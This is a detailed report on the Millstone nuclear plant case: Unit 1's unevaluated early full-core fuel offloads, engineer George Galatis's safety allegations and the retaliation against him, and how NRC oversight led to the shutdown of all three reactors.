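# How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles employee safety allegations, and the Millstone shutdown as a precedent for AI regulation

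## What rule did Millstone Unit 1 break, and who was meant to enforce it?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974, licenses commercial nuclear reactors in the United States and checks that their owners run them safely. It also receives, sorts and investigates safety concerns from plant employees. One of the best-known cases began at the Millstone Nuclear Power Station, a three-reactor plant in Waterford, Connecticut. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer with the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, questioned how the company handled fuel during refuelling at Unit 1, the oldest of the reactors. Four years later, all three reactors were idle.

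The argument over Unit 1 mixed the question of whether the company had broken a rule with the question of how much danger it had created. The NRC eventually concluded that the company had broken the agency's rules over about seventeen years, though on narrower grounds than Galatis alleged, and that the danger had been small. The evidence for the violations is firmer than the evidence that the danger was small.

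### The licence and the people who check it

A company needs an NRC licence to run a reactor, and the agency calls the holder the licensee. At Millstone the licensee was Northeast Utilities, acting through a subsidiary, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company. The licence is short, and most of a plant's obligations are in its licensing basis, the rules, commitments and safety analyses under which the NRC lets that plant run. When the NRC (1996) compared refuelling practice across the country, its staff pieced together each plant's licensing basis from the Final Safety Analysis Report (the licensee's description of the plant, with the calculations behind it), the technical specifications, the licence amendments and other official correspondence.

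An engineer calculating how warm a pool of water will get has to assume how much hot fuel goes into it and when. If the operators later move more fuel, or move it sooner, the calculation no longer applies. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, the central rule that Unit 1 broke, covers such changes. It lets a licensee depart from the plant or procedures described in the safety report without asking permission, unless the change raises an "unreviewed safety question." Roughly, this means the change could make an accident more likely or more severe than the NRC has already considered, or cause a new kind of accident. The licensee has to write an evaluation showing that no such question arises.

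The licensee is the first party responsible for compliance, and it does its own evaluations and reports its own lapses. The NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plant every day, provide the next check. Millstone had five of them in February 1996 and was due to get a sixth (NRC, 1996). Specialists from the regional office in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania, also inspect the plant, and the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation at headquarters reviews technical questions and licence amendment requests.

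Two further offices investigate people's conduct. The Office of Investigations looks into suspected deliberate violations and retaliation by licensees and their contractors. The Office of the Inspector General, which is independent of NRC management, investigates the agency's own staff and programmes. All of these offices played a part in the Millstone case after August 1995, when Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, filed a 2.206 petition, a public request that the NRC take enforcement action against a licensee. *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (Taylor, 1996) described their roles to the commissioners. The Inspector General's office had examined the matters raised in the petition and reported in December 1995. The Office of Investigations was pursuing possible wrongdoing by the company, while the reactor office planned an inspection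 of past practice and prepared the answer to the petition.

A worker who loses a job or a promotion after raising a nuclear safety concern can file a retaliation complaint with the US Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages. The NRC cannot order these remedies, but it can punish the licensee, because section 50.7 of its rules forbids discrimination against an employee for protected activity, which includes raising a safety concern with the employer or the agency. The NRC wrote that by early 1996 it had already imposed civil penalties for discrimination at Millstone.

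### Why spent fuel needs cooling

Unit 1 was a boiling water reactor that entered commercial service in 1970. Its core held 580 fuel assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods packed with uranium, and produced 2,011 megawatts of heat at full power. Every year or two, the operators shut the reactor down to replace the most depleted fuel, usually a quarter to a third of the total.

To do this, operators can either remove only the spent assemblies and rearrange the others inside the reactor vessel, or move the entire core into the storage pool, work on the empty vessel, and then put back the fuel that is still usable. The second method is called a full-core offload, and by 1996 most American plants used it routinely. The NRC regarded it as potentially good for safety, particularly for workers in or around the vessel.

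The drawback is heat. Splitting uranium leaves radioactive fragments, and these go on decaying, and giving off heat, after the chain reaction has stopped. No operator can switch this decay heat off. It falls quickly in the first hours and slowly after that. A textbook approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives its size:

P(t) = 0.066 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the reactor's full power, t the time since shutdown and T the time the fuel has spent in operation, both in seconds. For a core of Unit 1's power, with the 1,825 days of operation that the licensee used in its analysis, the formula gives about 28 million British thermal units (BTU) an hour at 65 hours after shutdown, 22 million at 150 hours and 19 million at 250. One BTU warms a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, and 23 million BTU an hour is a little under 7 megawatts. A longer wait reduces the heat, but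 after the first few days the amount of fuel matters more, because a third of a core gives off a third of the heat.

Spent fuel sits in racks at the bottom of a deep, steel-lined pool, where the water cools it and shields the workers above. At Unit 1, two pumps drove the pool water through two heat exchangers. The NRC said each exchanger was rated at 3.4 million BTU an hour with the pool at 125 °F (52 °C), or 6.8 million for the pair. That was far too little for a freshly unloaded core. For a large offload, the operators also used the shutdown cooling system, a much larger system that cools the reactor itself after it stops. Each of its two heat exchangers had a design rating of 22 million BTU an hour, and a connecting pipe let one of the system's two trains help cool the pool.

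### What the analysis allowed and what the plant did

The licensee had asked twice for permission to store more fuel in the pool, and both times it had to show that the water would stay cool enough. A 1977 amendment raised capacity from 1,100 assemblies to 2,184. In its *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (1989), the NRC approved a second amendment that raised it to 3,229.

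The second request was based on two scenarios. In a normal discharge, about a third of the core went into the pool after 150 hours (a little over six days) of decay. In an abnormal discharge, the whole core went in, with the first assembly moving 250 hours (a little over ten days) after shutdown. These required cooling times came from the safety analysis, so the licensee could shorten them, but only after an evaluation under section 50.59.

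Classifying a full-core offload as "abnormal" or, in the safety report, an "emergency" also meant that the cooling system faced an easier test. The licensee explained this in an October 1993 event report, which the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, later attached to a letter to the agency, UCS's *Fukushima Lessons Learned Tier 3 Items* (2012). The NRC's review criteria required the pool to stay within its temperature limit during a normal refuelling even if one piece of cooling equipment failed, but did not require this for an emergency offload. Unit 1 typically unloaded its full core, so its usual practice had been assessed against the easier test. When the engineers applied the harder one, assuming that shutdown cooling failed just as the last fuel arrived and that nobody intervened, they found that the pool would exceed its 150 °F (66 °C) design limit.

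The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), which followed a long inquiry by the Office of Investigations, set out the full extent of the departures. In ten refuelling outages between 1974 and 1991, Unit 1 began a full-core offload before the 250 hours had passed, and in seven of them it began before 150 hours. In one other outage, a partial offload began too early. The licensee had not evaluated any of these early offloads.

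| | Fuel moved | Earliest start after shutdown | Equipment failure assumed | Pool temperature limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal case, 1989 analysis | About one-third of the core | 150 hours | One pool pump | 150 °F |
| Abnormal case, 1989 analysis | Full core | 250 hours | None | 212 °F |
| Ten outages, 1974–1991 | Full core | Under 250 hours; under 150 in seven | No analysis done | No analysis done |
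| Amendment of November 1995 | Full core, as a normal event | 100 hours | One pool pump and one shutdown cooling pump | 140 °F |

Accounts of the case often say that Millstone moved fuel as little as 65 hours after shutdown. The NRC's notice doesn't state exactly how many hours after shutdown the moves began, so it can't confirm or rule out that figure. By the approximation above, a core gives off roughly 1.5 times as much heat at 65 hours as at 250 hours.

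The early starts were the first of four violations. The second was that from 1980 to 1991 the operators ran the pool and shutdown cooling systems together without a written procedure. The other two concerned what the company had told the agency. In its 1988 request for more storage, the company implied that the two scenarios were its actual methods. In the 1993 event report, it described an offload starting at 150 hours and left out at least seven outages in which the offload had started sooner.

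That last omission affected enforcement. In April 1994, the NRC relied on the event report and recorded a non-cited violation, which carries no formal sanction. In 1999, it concluded that it would have acted more severely had it known how often the fuel was moved early. It also judged that the company had shown "careless disregard" of requirements, which its enforcement policy treats as wilful. It still imposed no fine. The five-year time limit had run out for most of the violations, and the NRC said it would have waived a penalty anyway because it had already fined the company $2.1 million in 1997 for wider failings with the same causes, the reactors had spent about two years shut down, and the company had replaced nearly all its management.

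The central charge in Galatis's petition was that Unit 1 put more fuel into the pool than its licence amendments allowed, whatever the timing. In December 1995 the acting Inspector General said that refuelling may not have been consistent with the safety report. In May 1996 the staff listed Unit 1 among plants whose past full-core offloads potentially conflicted with the licensing basis. By 1999, however, the NRC had decided that routine full-core offloads broke no rule. It reasoned that the words "abnormal" and "emergency" could suggest that such offloads would be rare, but that it could not read those words as a promise to keep them rare. The company had also told NRC staff about the practice at a meeting on 16 June 1988, and the agency encouraged full-core offloads to reduce risk during shutdowns.

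This reading is defensible, but it is also convenient for the NRC, whose regional staff had known that Unit 1 unloaded its whole core, as the agency had acknowledged to Senator Joseph Lieberman (NRC, 1995). It also leaves a problem unresolved, because the engineers' reason for testing full-core offloads only against the less strict emergency standard does not hold if those offloads were routine. The November 1995 amendment addressed this for future offloads by approving the full-core offload as a normal event and assuming two equipment failures.

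Early press coverage added to the confusion about the rule. The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant* (August 1995) reported that the plant had kept 580 assemblies in a pool authorised to hold only a third as many. The pool was in fact licensed to hold 3,229. The disputed limits applied to how much freshly used fuel went into the pool during one refuelling, and how soon.

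### Galatis's numbers and the time to boil

Galatis found the problem while ordering a replacement part for one of the pool's heat exchangers. He needed to know the heat load to check the part's specification. TIME's *Nuclear Warriors* reported in 1996 that he found no calculation for what the plant was actually doing and concluded it had been "putting 23 million BTUs into a pool analyzed for 8 million".

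A BTU measures an amount of heat, so the two numbers can be compared only as rates. The NRC's figures support reading both as BTU per hour. In the analysis behind the 1995 amendment, a full core plus all the older fuel in the pool produced 22.54 million BTU an hour. This agreement shows that Galatis's higher figure was realistic, though it doesn't prove he used the same method, since that analysis assumed a pool stocked with discharges up to 2009. His 8 million plausibly came from a third of Unit 1's core 150 hours after shutdown, which gives off about 7 million BTU an hour on the approximation above, plus a little from older fuel in the pool.

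On that reading, the gap between 8 and 23 million comes almost entirely from the amount of fuel, the part of the complaint that the NRC later set aside. The comparison is also between a full core and the analysis for a partial one. The safety report did contain a full-core case, which relied on shutdown cooling and the 250-hour wait. Galatis was right that the plant operated outside its analysis, but the two numbers make it look further outside than it was.

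What the numbers meant for safety depends on what happens if the cooling stops. The time before the water boils is

t = m × c × ΔT ÷ P

where m is the mass of water, c its specific heat (4.19 kilojoules per kilogram per degree Celsius), ΔT the rise in temperature to boiling and P the heat from the fuel. Take an illustrative pool of 1,000 tonnes at 38 °C. Warming it to 100 °C takes about 260 billion joules. At 23 million BTU an hour, which is 24 billion joules an hour, the pool starts to boil after about 11 hours. At 8 million it takes about 31 hours.

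The licensee calculated, in the analysis that the NRC reviewed in 1995, that Unit 1's pool would take at least about 5 hours to start boiling. This time is shorter because the licensee assumed that cooling would fail when the pool was hottest, about 144 °F (62 °C), and under the largest design heat load, 26.14 million BTU an hour. Those numbers imply that the pool held roughly 880 tonnes of water, fairly close to the illustrative 1,000. Once boiling began, the pool would lose at most 57 gallons a minute, or about 13 cubic metres an hour. At that rate it would take nearly three days to boil dry, although the tops of the fuel assemblies would emerge well before then.

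### The dispute over the danger

Galatis told the Monitor that if an earthquake or some other stress struck during an outage, the water covering the fuel could boil away and the fuel would probably melt, releasing dangerous amounts of radiation. He had noted as early as 1992 that some of the pool's cooling pipes lacked the earthquake resistance the plant was supposed to have. According to the NRC notice of a partial decision on the petition, the petition's requests included an independent analysis of the radiation dose beyond the site if the pool lost all its water.

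Several consultants hired by the company agreed with Galatis, at least in part. Holtec International, which had done the heat calculations for the 1988 storage request, agreed that the pool raised an unanalysed safety question and later warned that a loss of primary cooling could heat it to 216 °F (102 °C), according to TIME. A second firm also agreed with him. So did James Partlow, a retired NRC official whom the company brought in next, and who rebuked it for taking so long to respond. On TIME's account, these advisers mostly endorsed the complaint that the plant had a licensing problem which needed an answer. Only Holtec's temperature estimate directly concerns the hazard, and it assumes that the pool has lost its primary cooling without estimating how likely that is.

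Eric DeBarba, then the company's vice president for nuclear engineering, told TIME in response that the calculations were too conservative, that experience showed no problem, and that operators would have plenty of time to correct one if it developed. He added that in 1977 the NRC had let the company choose a full-core offload where it was "necessary or desirable for operational considerations".

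The argument that the pool had never boiled is weak, because the cooling had worked during those outages. The 1977 statement addresses only whether the plant was permitted to unload the whole core, so it doesn't justify starting early. The argument that the 5-hour estimate was conservative is stronger. The estimate ignored evaporation, assumed that nobody added water, and treated the pool as sealed off. In practice, operators using the shared cooling kept open the gate between the pool and the flooded space above the reactor, which gave the heat far more water to warm.

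Galatis told The Christian Science Monitor that offloading the entire core could save about $18 million and 30 days of lost operation, while bringing the pool up to its licensing standards would cost $5 million to $15 million. The NRC stressed that an empty reactor benefited workers. An empty vessel may well make maintenance safer, but moving the fuel sooner mainly shortens the outage. UCS made this second point in its 2012 letter, arguing that shorter outages did not improve safety and had come about purely for profit.

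The NRC staff assessed the risk at Unit 1 in November 1995 and found it low. Two separate emergency power supplies could run the cooling equipment. The backup water source met the standard for surviving an earthquake, and the fire protection system could also supply water, so 5 hours was enough time for operators to connect one of them. The staff also cited devices that kept the pool from siphoning itself empty through its pipes. The assessment partly answers Galatis's earthquake scenario, since boiling alone could melt the fuel only if nobody managed to add water for a day or more. It is a weaker answer to a sudden loss of water, for which the staff listed protective features but did not calculate a dose.

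Another reason for caution is that the plant the staff assessed in 1995 differed slightly from the one that had run from 1974 to 1991. The company had just added a pipe so that either train of shutdown cooling could serve the pool, where previously only one could. It had also written procedures for the connection and accepted a limit of 140 °F. With those changes, the staff approved a wait of just 100 hours, shorter than either of the old cooling times. An early offload could evidently be made safe, but the approval is poor evidence about outages in which a single failure might have left the pool with only its own two small heat exchangers.

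The best evidence for those years is the 1999 notice. The NRC found no actual safety consequences, because the heat never exceeded what the pool and shutdown systems could remove together and the temperature never passed the design limit. In most of the outages, however, the peak heat load was more than the pool's own heat exchangers could handle, so the pool could have overheated, and running the two systems without procedures made them less reliable. In a press release the same day, the NRC (1999) said that safety margins "were always preserved". That is true in the sense that cooling capacity always exceeded the heat, but it omits how much of that capacity depended on a connection the operators had no written instructions for using.

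### Other plants, before and after

Before Galatis, the engineer David Lochbaum, who later wrote the 2012 letter for UCS, and his colleague Donald Prevatte had reported a fuel pool problem at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania to the NRC. They worried that a reactor accident could also knock out the pool's cooling, and that steam from the boiling pool could then disable emergency equipment the reactor still needed. Lochbaum told TIME that the agency did not read their full report. The two men turned to members of Congress and pushed for a public hearing. The NRC conceded that they had some valid points, set up a task force and in 1993 sent a notice, which required no action, to the 35 American reactors that shared Susquehanna's design, including Millstone Unit 1.

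The Susquehanna scenario overlaps only partly with Galatis's. The pool is hottest during a full-core offload, but once all the fuel has left the reactor, the equipment that steam might damage has no fuel there to protect. The NRC staff relied on this point when they judged the Unit 1 practice safe. The Susquehanna concern applies while fuel is still in the reactor, when the pool usually holds older, cooler fuel and takes much longer to boil.

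After Millstone, the NRC checked refuelling practices at the country's other reactors. Between the end of 1995 and May 1996, its staff visited plant sites and company offices and compared each reactor's refuelling procedures with its licensing basis. Most of the country's 110 reactors passed. Fifteen units at nine sites, including Unit 1, had needed to change either their practices or their licensing documents, which the NRC took as a sign that some of them had broken their own limits in the past. At some plants, the procedures did too little to ensure that fuel cooled in the reactor for as long as the analysis assumed. Another eighteen units had not updated their safety reports to match their current licensing basis.

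The NRC staff concluded that the design and operation of the country's fuel pools posed no undue risk to the public. They added that the agency had accepted different cooling designs under changing review criteria over the years, so two plants could both obey their limits and still have quite different margins of safety. Whether a plant complied with its licensing basis was therefore, by itself, a poor guide to its pool's margin of safety.

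By May 1996 all three Millstone reactors were shut, and Taylor told the commissioners that the problems his staff had found there were broader and more serious than the refuelling discrepancies at any plant in the survey.

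## How did one engineer's concern lead to the shutdown of three reactors?

Galatis's complaint led indirectly to the Millstone shutdowns. After he petitioned the NRC in August 1995, the agency and its Inspector General looked into Unit 1. The NRC demanded sworn information on how the reactor would comply with its licence, and wider checks found old defects in the other two reactors. Unit 1 had already been idle for about four months when TIME put Galatis on its cover on 4 March 1996, contrary to a popular story that press coverage closed the plants.

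Most of the public account of events inside the company comes from TIME, which relied largely on Galatis and his supporters. *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness*, a sympathetic profile published by Christianity Today in 2000, says Eric Pooley, who wrote the TIME article, became convinced of Galatis's integrity at a fundraiser for We the People. TIME also interviewed company executives and the NRC's chairwoman, and NRC documents confirm the main dates from late 1993 onwards.

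### Two years inside the company

In March 1992, according to TIME, Galatis asked George Betancourt, another senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, how long Unit 1 had been unloading its full core. Betancourt said it had been doing so since the early 1970s. Galatis wanted to tell the NRC at once. Betancourt agreed that he had found a real problem, warned him that reporting it would make him "dogmeat", and promised to back him.

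Galatis first raised his concern with his own management. The NRC later dated the issue to June 1992, which is probably when he raised it formally. In January 1993 he pushed for a meeting with Richard Kacich, the company's director of nuclear licensing, and asked for an outside review by Holtec, a consultancy that later agreed with him. By May 1993, when he sent a memo to DeBarba, the vice president for nuclear engineering, he was threatening to go to the NRC. DeBarba set up a task force on what people in the company had begun to call "George's issues". In TIME's view, its purpose was to appease Galatis and keep him from going public. DeBarba told the magazine that the company had been internally debating a legitimate difference of professional opinion.

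By October 1993 Galatis was writing to the company's president and to John Opeka, the head of its nuclear group, and mentioning the criminal penalties for intentional misconduct in dealings with the NRC. Opeka objected to his tone but hired a second consultant, who also agreed with Galatis. On 18 October the company filed the event report admitting that a full-core offload might overheat the pool.

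The internal argument continued after the report. In December, Partlow, the retired NRC official, questioned Galatis for four hours about his agenda and motives. Galatis said he had felt like a victim put on trial. Partlow changed sides after Galatis showed him the technical reports, and in two memos to Kacich in March 1994 he suggested that the company reward Galatis for working within its system. The company formed another task force and left the cooling system as it was. That spring the operators made what TIME called "a bow to Galatis" by moving the core in stages during refuelling, though they still moved all of it.

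### What the NRC did with his allegation

Galatis decided to contact the NRC in 1994, according to Christianity Today, but the exact day is unclear. The NRC's Office of Investigations opened its case on the Unit 1 offloads on 6 May 1994, which is the best official evidence of when the agency had his allegation. However, the company's event report could also have prompted the case.

Galatis kept sending allegations to the agency. TIME reported that four months passed before he heard from Donald Driskill, an agent in the Office of Investigations, and that Galatis found him too relaxed about the matter. Driskill discussed the charges with the company, a breach of confidentiality that the NRC called "inadvertent". When Galatis's lawyer, Ernest Hadley, complained that the company was harassing his client, Driskill suggested that Hadley take it up with the company's lawyer.

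By the summer of 1995, the company had reason to settle the question, because it planned to unload Unit 1 again in October. On 10 June Jim Andersen, the NRC's project manager for the reactor, visited the site to discuss the options with Kacich's staff, but he would not meet Galatis. The company could apply for a licence amendment, which meant an NRC review and public comment, or it could update its own safety report. Updating the report was quicker, but the rules allowed it only if the practice raised no unreviewed safety question. Andersen recommended the amendment as "cleaner", and the company applied for one on 28 July.

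Betancourt had meanwhile kept his promise. On 10 July he gave Ken Jenison, an inspector from the NRC's regional office, testimony supporting Galatis's allegations.

### The petition and the letter of 26 October

On 21 August 1995 Galatis and We the People filed their 2.206 petition. Besides the analysis of a drained pool, they asked the NRC to revoke Unit 1's licence until the plant complied with it, keep the licence suspended for 60 days after that, take enforcement action against the company, and refuse the amendment.

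A week later, they added that Units 2 and 3 and the company's Seabrook plant in New Hampshire had also violated their licences by unloading full cores. In December 1996, the NRC staff concluded that Unit 2 did not routinely unload its full core and that Unit 3 and Seabrook could do so safely. Galatis was right to suspect trouble at Units 2 and 3, but the staff's findings did not support his specific charge against them.

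William Russell, the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, replied on 26 October. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issuance of Final Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (1999), the staff excluded only the request to refuse the amendment, because it was a licensing matter and not a request for enforcement. The staff accepted the rest of the petition and promised to act on it within a reasonable time. TIME's account, in which Russell told Galatis and Hadley that their petition was "outside of the scope" of the rule, makes the letter sound like an outright rejection.

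However, the part it excluded had a deadline. The NRC had a separate procedure for contesting an amendment, and Taylor recorded that the agency had received a hearing request on 29 September and set up a licensing board on 16 October to rule on it. The staff went ahead and granted the amendment on 9 November, two weeks after Russell's letter. In *NRC Staff Authorizes Full Reactor Core Offload at Millstone Unit 1* (1995), the agency said it had independently verified the company's calculations.

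A day earlier, the staff had held a public meeting in Waterford, which the NRC arranged at short notice because public interest was rising. They would not discuss how the company had refuelled in the past because investigations were still open. TIME reported that fuel began moving the morning after the approval, and the operators finished on 19 November.

Hadley complained that the NRC had ignored his client and denied his motion, "then validated his concerns after the fact". He had a point about the amendment, because Russell told the company in December that the NRC had based its approval on design changes, revised procedures and tighter controls that "did not exist during prior refueling activities".

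### Dividing the delay

Galatis found the problem in March 1992. The NRC first demanded a sworn account of Unit 1's compliance 45 months later, on 12 December 1995. How much of that delay is attributable to the company depends on when the NRC can be said to have known about the problem.

| Event that starts the NRC's share | Months with the company alone | Months with the NRC aware |
|---|---|---|
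| June 1993: the NRC's project manager learns that the practice is a problem | 15 | 30 |
| 18 October 1993: the company files its event report | 19 | 26 |
| 6 May 1994: the Office of Investigations opens its case | 26 | 19 |

The June 1993 date comes from Andersen's statement to the Inspector General, as TIME reported. He said he had always known that Unit 1 unloaded its full core but learned only then that this was a problem, and he did not tell his superiors. It seems fairer to count the NRC's share of the delay from October 1993, when the agency had formal written notice. By that count, the NRC was responsible for more of the delay than the company.

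TIME and the NRC judged the company's 19-month delay differently. TIME wrote that Galatis's supervisors spent 18 months denying the problem and refusing to report it, although the rules required a report within 30 days. In 1999 the NRC called the company "slow to recognize" the problem but found that the delay broke no rule, because Unit 1 unloaded no fuel while the company was studying the question and the company reported promptly once it had its contractor's analysis. The two accounts differ on when the company knew enough to report. According to TIME, Holtec had apparently sided with Galatis before his May 1993 memo, at least five months before the event report. If that was the analysis the NRC meant, the agency was lenient in calling the report prompt.

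The company's incomplete event report partly excuses the NRC's share of the failure, but the missing details were available at the plant. According to TIME, Galatis went to the company's document room on 6 October 1995, asked for the operators' logs on microfiche, and found fuel movements as early as 65 hours after shutdown. By then the NRC's Office of Investigations had kept its case open for seventeen months. It closed the case on 29 March 1996, and the NRC did not issue the resulting violations until May 1999.

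### How each reactor came to stop

| | Stopped | Reason at the time | NRC demand for sworn information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | Early November 1995 | Planned refuelling | 12 December 1995 |
| Unit 2 | February 1996 | Containment sump screens | By 4 April 1996 |
| Unit 3 | March 1996 | Containment isolation valve | 4 April 1996 |

Unit 1 shut down for a routine refuelling. The company had told The Christian Science Monitor in August that the outage would come that autumn. NukeWorker's *Millstone*, a page on a website for nuclear plant workers, dates the shutdown to November 1995. The amendment required the fuel to cool for 100 hours before it was moved, so if the move began on the morning of 10 November, the reactor had stopped by about the 6th.

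On 5 December the acting Inspector General presented his preliminary findings at a public meeting in New London. A week later Russell wrote to the company under section 50.54(f) of the NRC's rules, which lets the agency require information under oath when it is deciding whether to suspend, modify or revoke a licence. At least seven days before restarting Unit 1, the company had to explain what it had done to ensure that the reactor would run in line with its licence, the regulations and its safety report.

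TIME described this as a demand for "a complete review of every system". Russell's letter contained no such instruction, but the company could hardly swear that the plant matched its licensing basis without checking it system by system. Nuclear Engineering International later reported that workers at Unit 3 had reviewed all of the plant's specifications and licensing documents against the actual equipment.

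Unit 2 shut down in February 1996 because of its containment sump screens, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In an accident, water collects in a sump at the bottom of the reactor building, and pumps recirculate it to cool the core. The screens keep debris out of those pumps. The company's later operating reports to the NRC counted Unit 2's idle time as a forced outage rather than a planned refuelling.

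Unit 3 shut down in March because of a problem with a containment isolation valve, which seals a pipe where it passes through the wall of the reactor building. On 4 April Russell sent the company a demand like the one he had made for Unit 1. In the letter, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1996) released, he wrote that the company had recently found design deficiencies more than ten years old in these valves and in an emergency spray system.

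NRC inspectors had also found plastic shipping plugs still in place on two instruments at Unit 3, where the manufacturer called for steel ones. The company then identified another 96 instruments that needed correction. In 1990 the company had also bypassed the automatic start of a cooling-water pump and relied on operators to start it by hand. It had not properly evaluated that change, a failure similar to the one over the early offloads at Unit 1.

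The company took the reactors out of service itself. Russell sent his letters about Units 1 and 3 after those reactors had stopped, and he did not order the company in either letter to keep them shut. During the first months, the company could in principle have restarted a reactor once it had supplied the required information, but it risked losing the licence if the NRC was not satisfied.

In July 1996, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC moved Millstone into its Category 3, which meant that the company could no longer restart any unit without the agency's authorisation. On 14 August, the NRC also ordered an independent check of each reactor. The company itself decided in July 1998 to close Unit 1 permanently.

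The NRC never suspended a Millstone licence, according to Christianity Today, and the agency's own documents support this. Collins's *Final Director's Decision Pursuant to 10 CFR 2.206* records that two activists, Deborah Katz and Paul Gunter, were still asking the agency to suspend or revoke the company's licences in November 1996. In *NRC Completes Review of Millstone Public Petition* (1999), the agency told the public that Galatis's requests for suspension and revocation were "no longer necessary" because Unit 1 had closed permanently. In the formal decision, it classed the same requests as partially granted, a loose use of the term, since the company itself had decided to close the reactor.

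### Did press coverage close the plants?

TIME's article can't have closed Unit 1. The magazine itself reported that the reactor was "still shut down", and gave the credit to Galatis.

Unit 1 stopped for a scheduled refuelling, but that does not explain why it stayed shut. By the time the operators finished unloading the core on 19 November, the amendment and the changes to the plant had largely solved the fuel problem for the future. The next obstacle was Russell's demand of 12 December. He opened the letter by giving as his reasons Galatis's petition and the acting Inspector General's public statement that the company might have violated its licence. The Inspector General's office had begun looking into the matter after the petition arrived. Russell's letter is the best-documented link between Galatis and the length of the shutdown.

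The history of other plants suggests that the offloads alone would not have kept a reactor idle for long. When the NRC's 1996 survey found similar discrepancies elsewhere, the agency let the owners correct the paperwork or the practice before the next refuelling. Millstone's Unit 2 did not even share the practice. Millstone differed from the other plants in the range of its other defects, which had a long history. In a 1991 internal report that TIME obtained, Mario Bonaca, an engineering director at the company, warned of chronic failures to follow procedures, unresolved hardware problems, and managers who tolerated wilful violations of the rules.

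Galatis helped start the search that uncovered the old defects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated in 1999 that following up the fuel-pool issues in his petition had led "in part" to the discovery of the wider problems that the company had to fix before any reactor could restart. The agency did not say how much the follow-up contributed.

Publicity also played some role, though most of the evidence comes from before the TIME cover. The Monitor covered the petition in August 1995, and by the autumn Connecticut's politicians were asking about the plant's safety. The NRC's chairwoman, Shirley Ann Jackson, wrote to Senator Lieberman on 30 November that the NRC should have paid attention to the refuelling sooner. The agency put all three units on its watch list of troubled plants in January 1996, and by 23 January it had decided to send a team to inspect how Millstone handled faulty equipment.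 Public attention probably made it harder for the NRC to treat the amendment as settling the matter. No NRC document gives publicity as a reason for keeping a reactor shut, but an agency would be unlikely to put that in writing.

The case for TIME's influence is strongest at Unit 3, because that reactor shut down after the article came out. On 7 March, three days after the cover date, the NRC asked the company about possible problems there, and it started a special inspection soon afterwards. But the agency was responding to an internal company report of 22 February, which had already warned that Unit 3 might have the same kinds of defect as Unit 1. The article may have made the NRC act faster or more severely, but it did not cause the valve deficiencies, which had existed for more than a decade.

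The TIME story could have influenced the NRC somewhat before its cover date. News magazines usually go on sale about a week before the date they carry, and TIME had been pressing NRC officials for interviews before then, so the agency knew a critical story was coming. But the fault in Unit 2's sump screens was reason enough for a shutdown in February, and nothing ties it to the magazine.

### Galatis and Betancourt at work

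Galatis told Christianity Today that colleagues got up and left when he sat down to lunch in the cafeteria, and that meetings fell silent when he walked in. People spread rumours that he was an alcoholic, and his performance evaluation suffered. After the petition made his case public, co-workers confronted him in the corridors and told him to shut up and keep his job.

Much of this account comes from Galatis himself, but other evidence supports some of it. Susan Perry Luxton, who lived near the plant and founded a local watchdog group, said town officials had told her that Galatis was a drunk and an embittered employee. TIME reported that before a public meeting in autumn 1995, senior vice president Don Miller warned staff in a memo that "experienced antinuclear activists" wanted to shut the station and eliminate 2,500 jobs. A colleague who had a daughter then told Galatis he was taking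 food out of her mouth. When DeBarba assembled a team to prepare the pool for that autumn's offload, he left out Galatis and Betancourt. The team identified six serious problems, most of which Galatis had already raised.

Betancourt told TIME that less than a week after he testified to the NRC, Janice Roncaioli of the human resources office called him in, complained that he was not a "team player" and went through the company's termination policies. Roncaioli called his account "slanted" and declined to say more, citing employee confidentiality. The timing looks bad for the company, but neither version of the conversation has independent confirmation.

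The company's public answers were mostly general. When Galatis filed his petition, a spokesman said the company took it "very seriously" and would judge it on its merits. Galatis's supporters objected to the bonus system, which according to TIME rewarded employees who did not raise costly safety issues. The company replied that it had separate bonuses for employees who raised such issues, though Galatis never received one. Its chief executive told TIME that the company had been working on its culture but that fundamental change was hard.

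Galatis's experience at Northeast Utilities does not appear to have been unusual. In an internal document from 1996, the company reported that 38% of employees did not trust their managers enough to raise concerns willingly. An NRC study had found that the company's workers filed safety and harassment allegations at three times the industry average. About two dozen Millstone employees had claimed in recent years that the company fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns, and the NRC had fined the company in two of those cases. One of those two cases involved Paul Blanch, an engineer who had found faults in Unit 3's safety instruments. Blanch told TIME that Galatis had watched what happened to him and knew what to expect from both the company and the NRC.

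Jackson would not meet Galatis or take his phone call, on the grounds that he was a party to a formal proceeding. Galatis left the company in 1996 under a severance agreement, and by 2000 he was studying at a seminary, hoping to become a pastor.

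## Why had the NRC not acted on what its own staff knew?

The NRC had written rules for handling safety allegations years before Galatis found the problem at Unit 1, so it didn't fail to act for lack of a procedure. The best-documented reason is that NRC inspectors watched the plant unload its whole core without knowing how the plant's safety analysis treated the practice. Official reviewers also found that NRC staff tended to see allegations as a distraction from more important work. The Inspector General found no evidence of a cover-up, but that doesn't establish that the agency kept a proper distance from the company.

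### The procedures already on paper

NRC staff had followed approved procedures for allegations since December 1982, and the agency issued a formal policy in June 1987. *Office Letter No. 1003, Revision 1* (Murley, 1990) set out the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation's own version. Any employee who received an allegation had five working days to pass it to the Office Allegation Coordinator, the official who kept the files and tracked the cases. If the reactor office kept the case, its Allegation Review Board had to meet within ten working days of hearing about it.

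The board consisted of the director of the reactor inspection division, the coordinator and a senior manager responsible for the plant in question. They judged how significant the allegation might be for safety, approved a plan and schedule for resolving it, and decided whether to bring in the Office of Investigations. They referred suspected wrongdoing by NRC employees to the Inspector General. Within ten working days of the meeting, staff had to tell the alleger how they understood the concern, so that he or she could correct them. Staff wrote again at the end to explain what the agency had done. They could not give the company copies of the alleger's letters.

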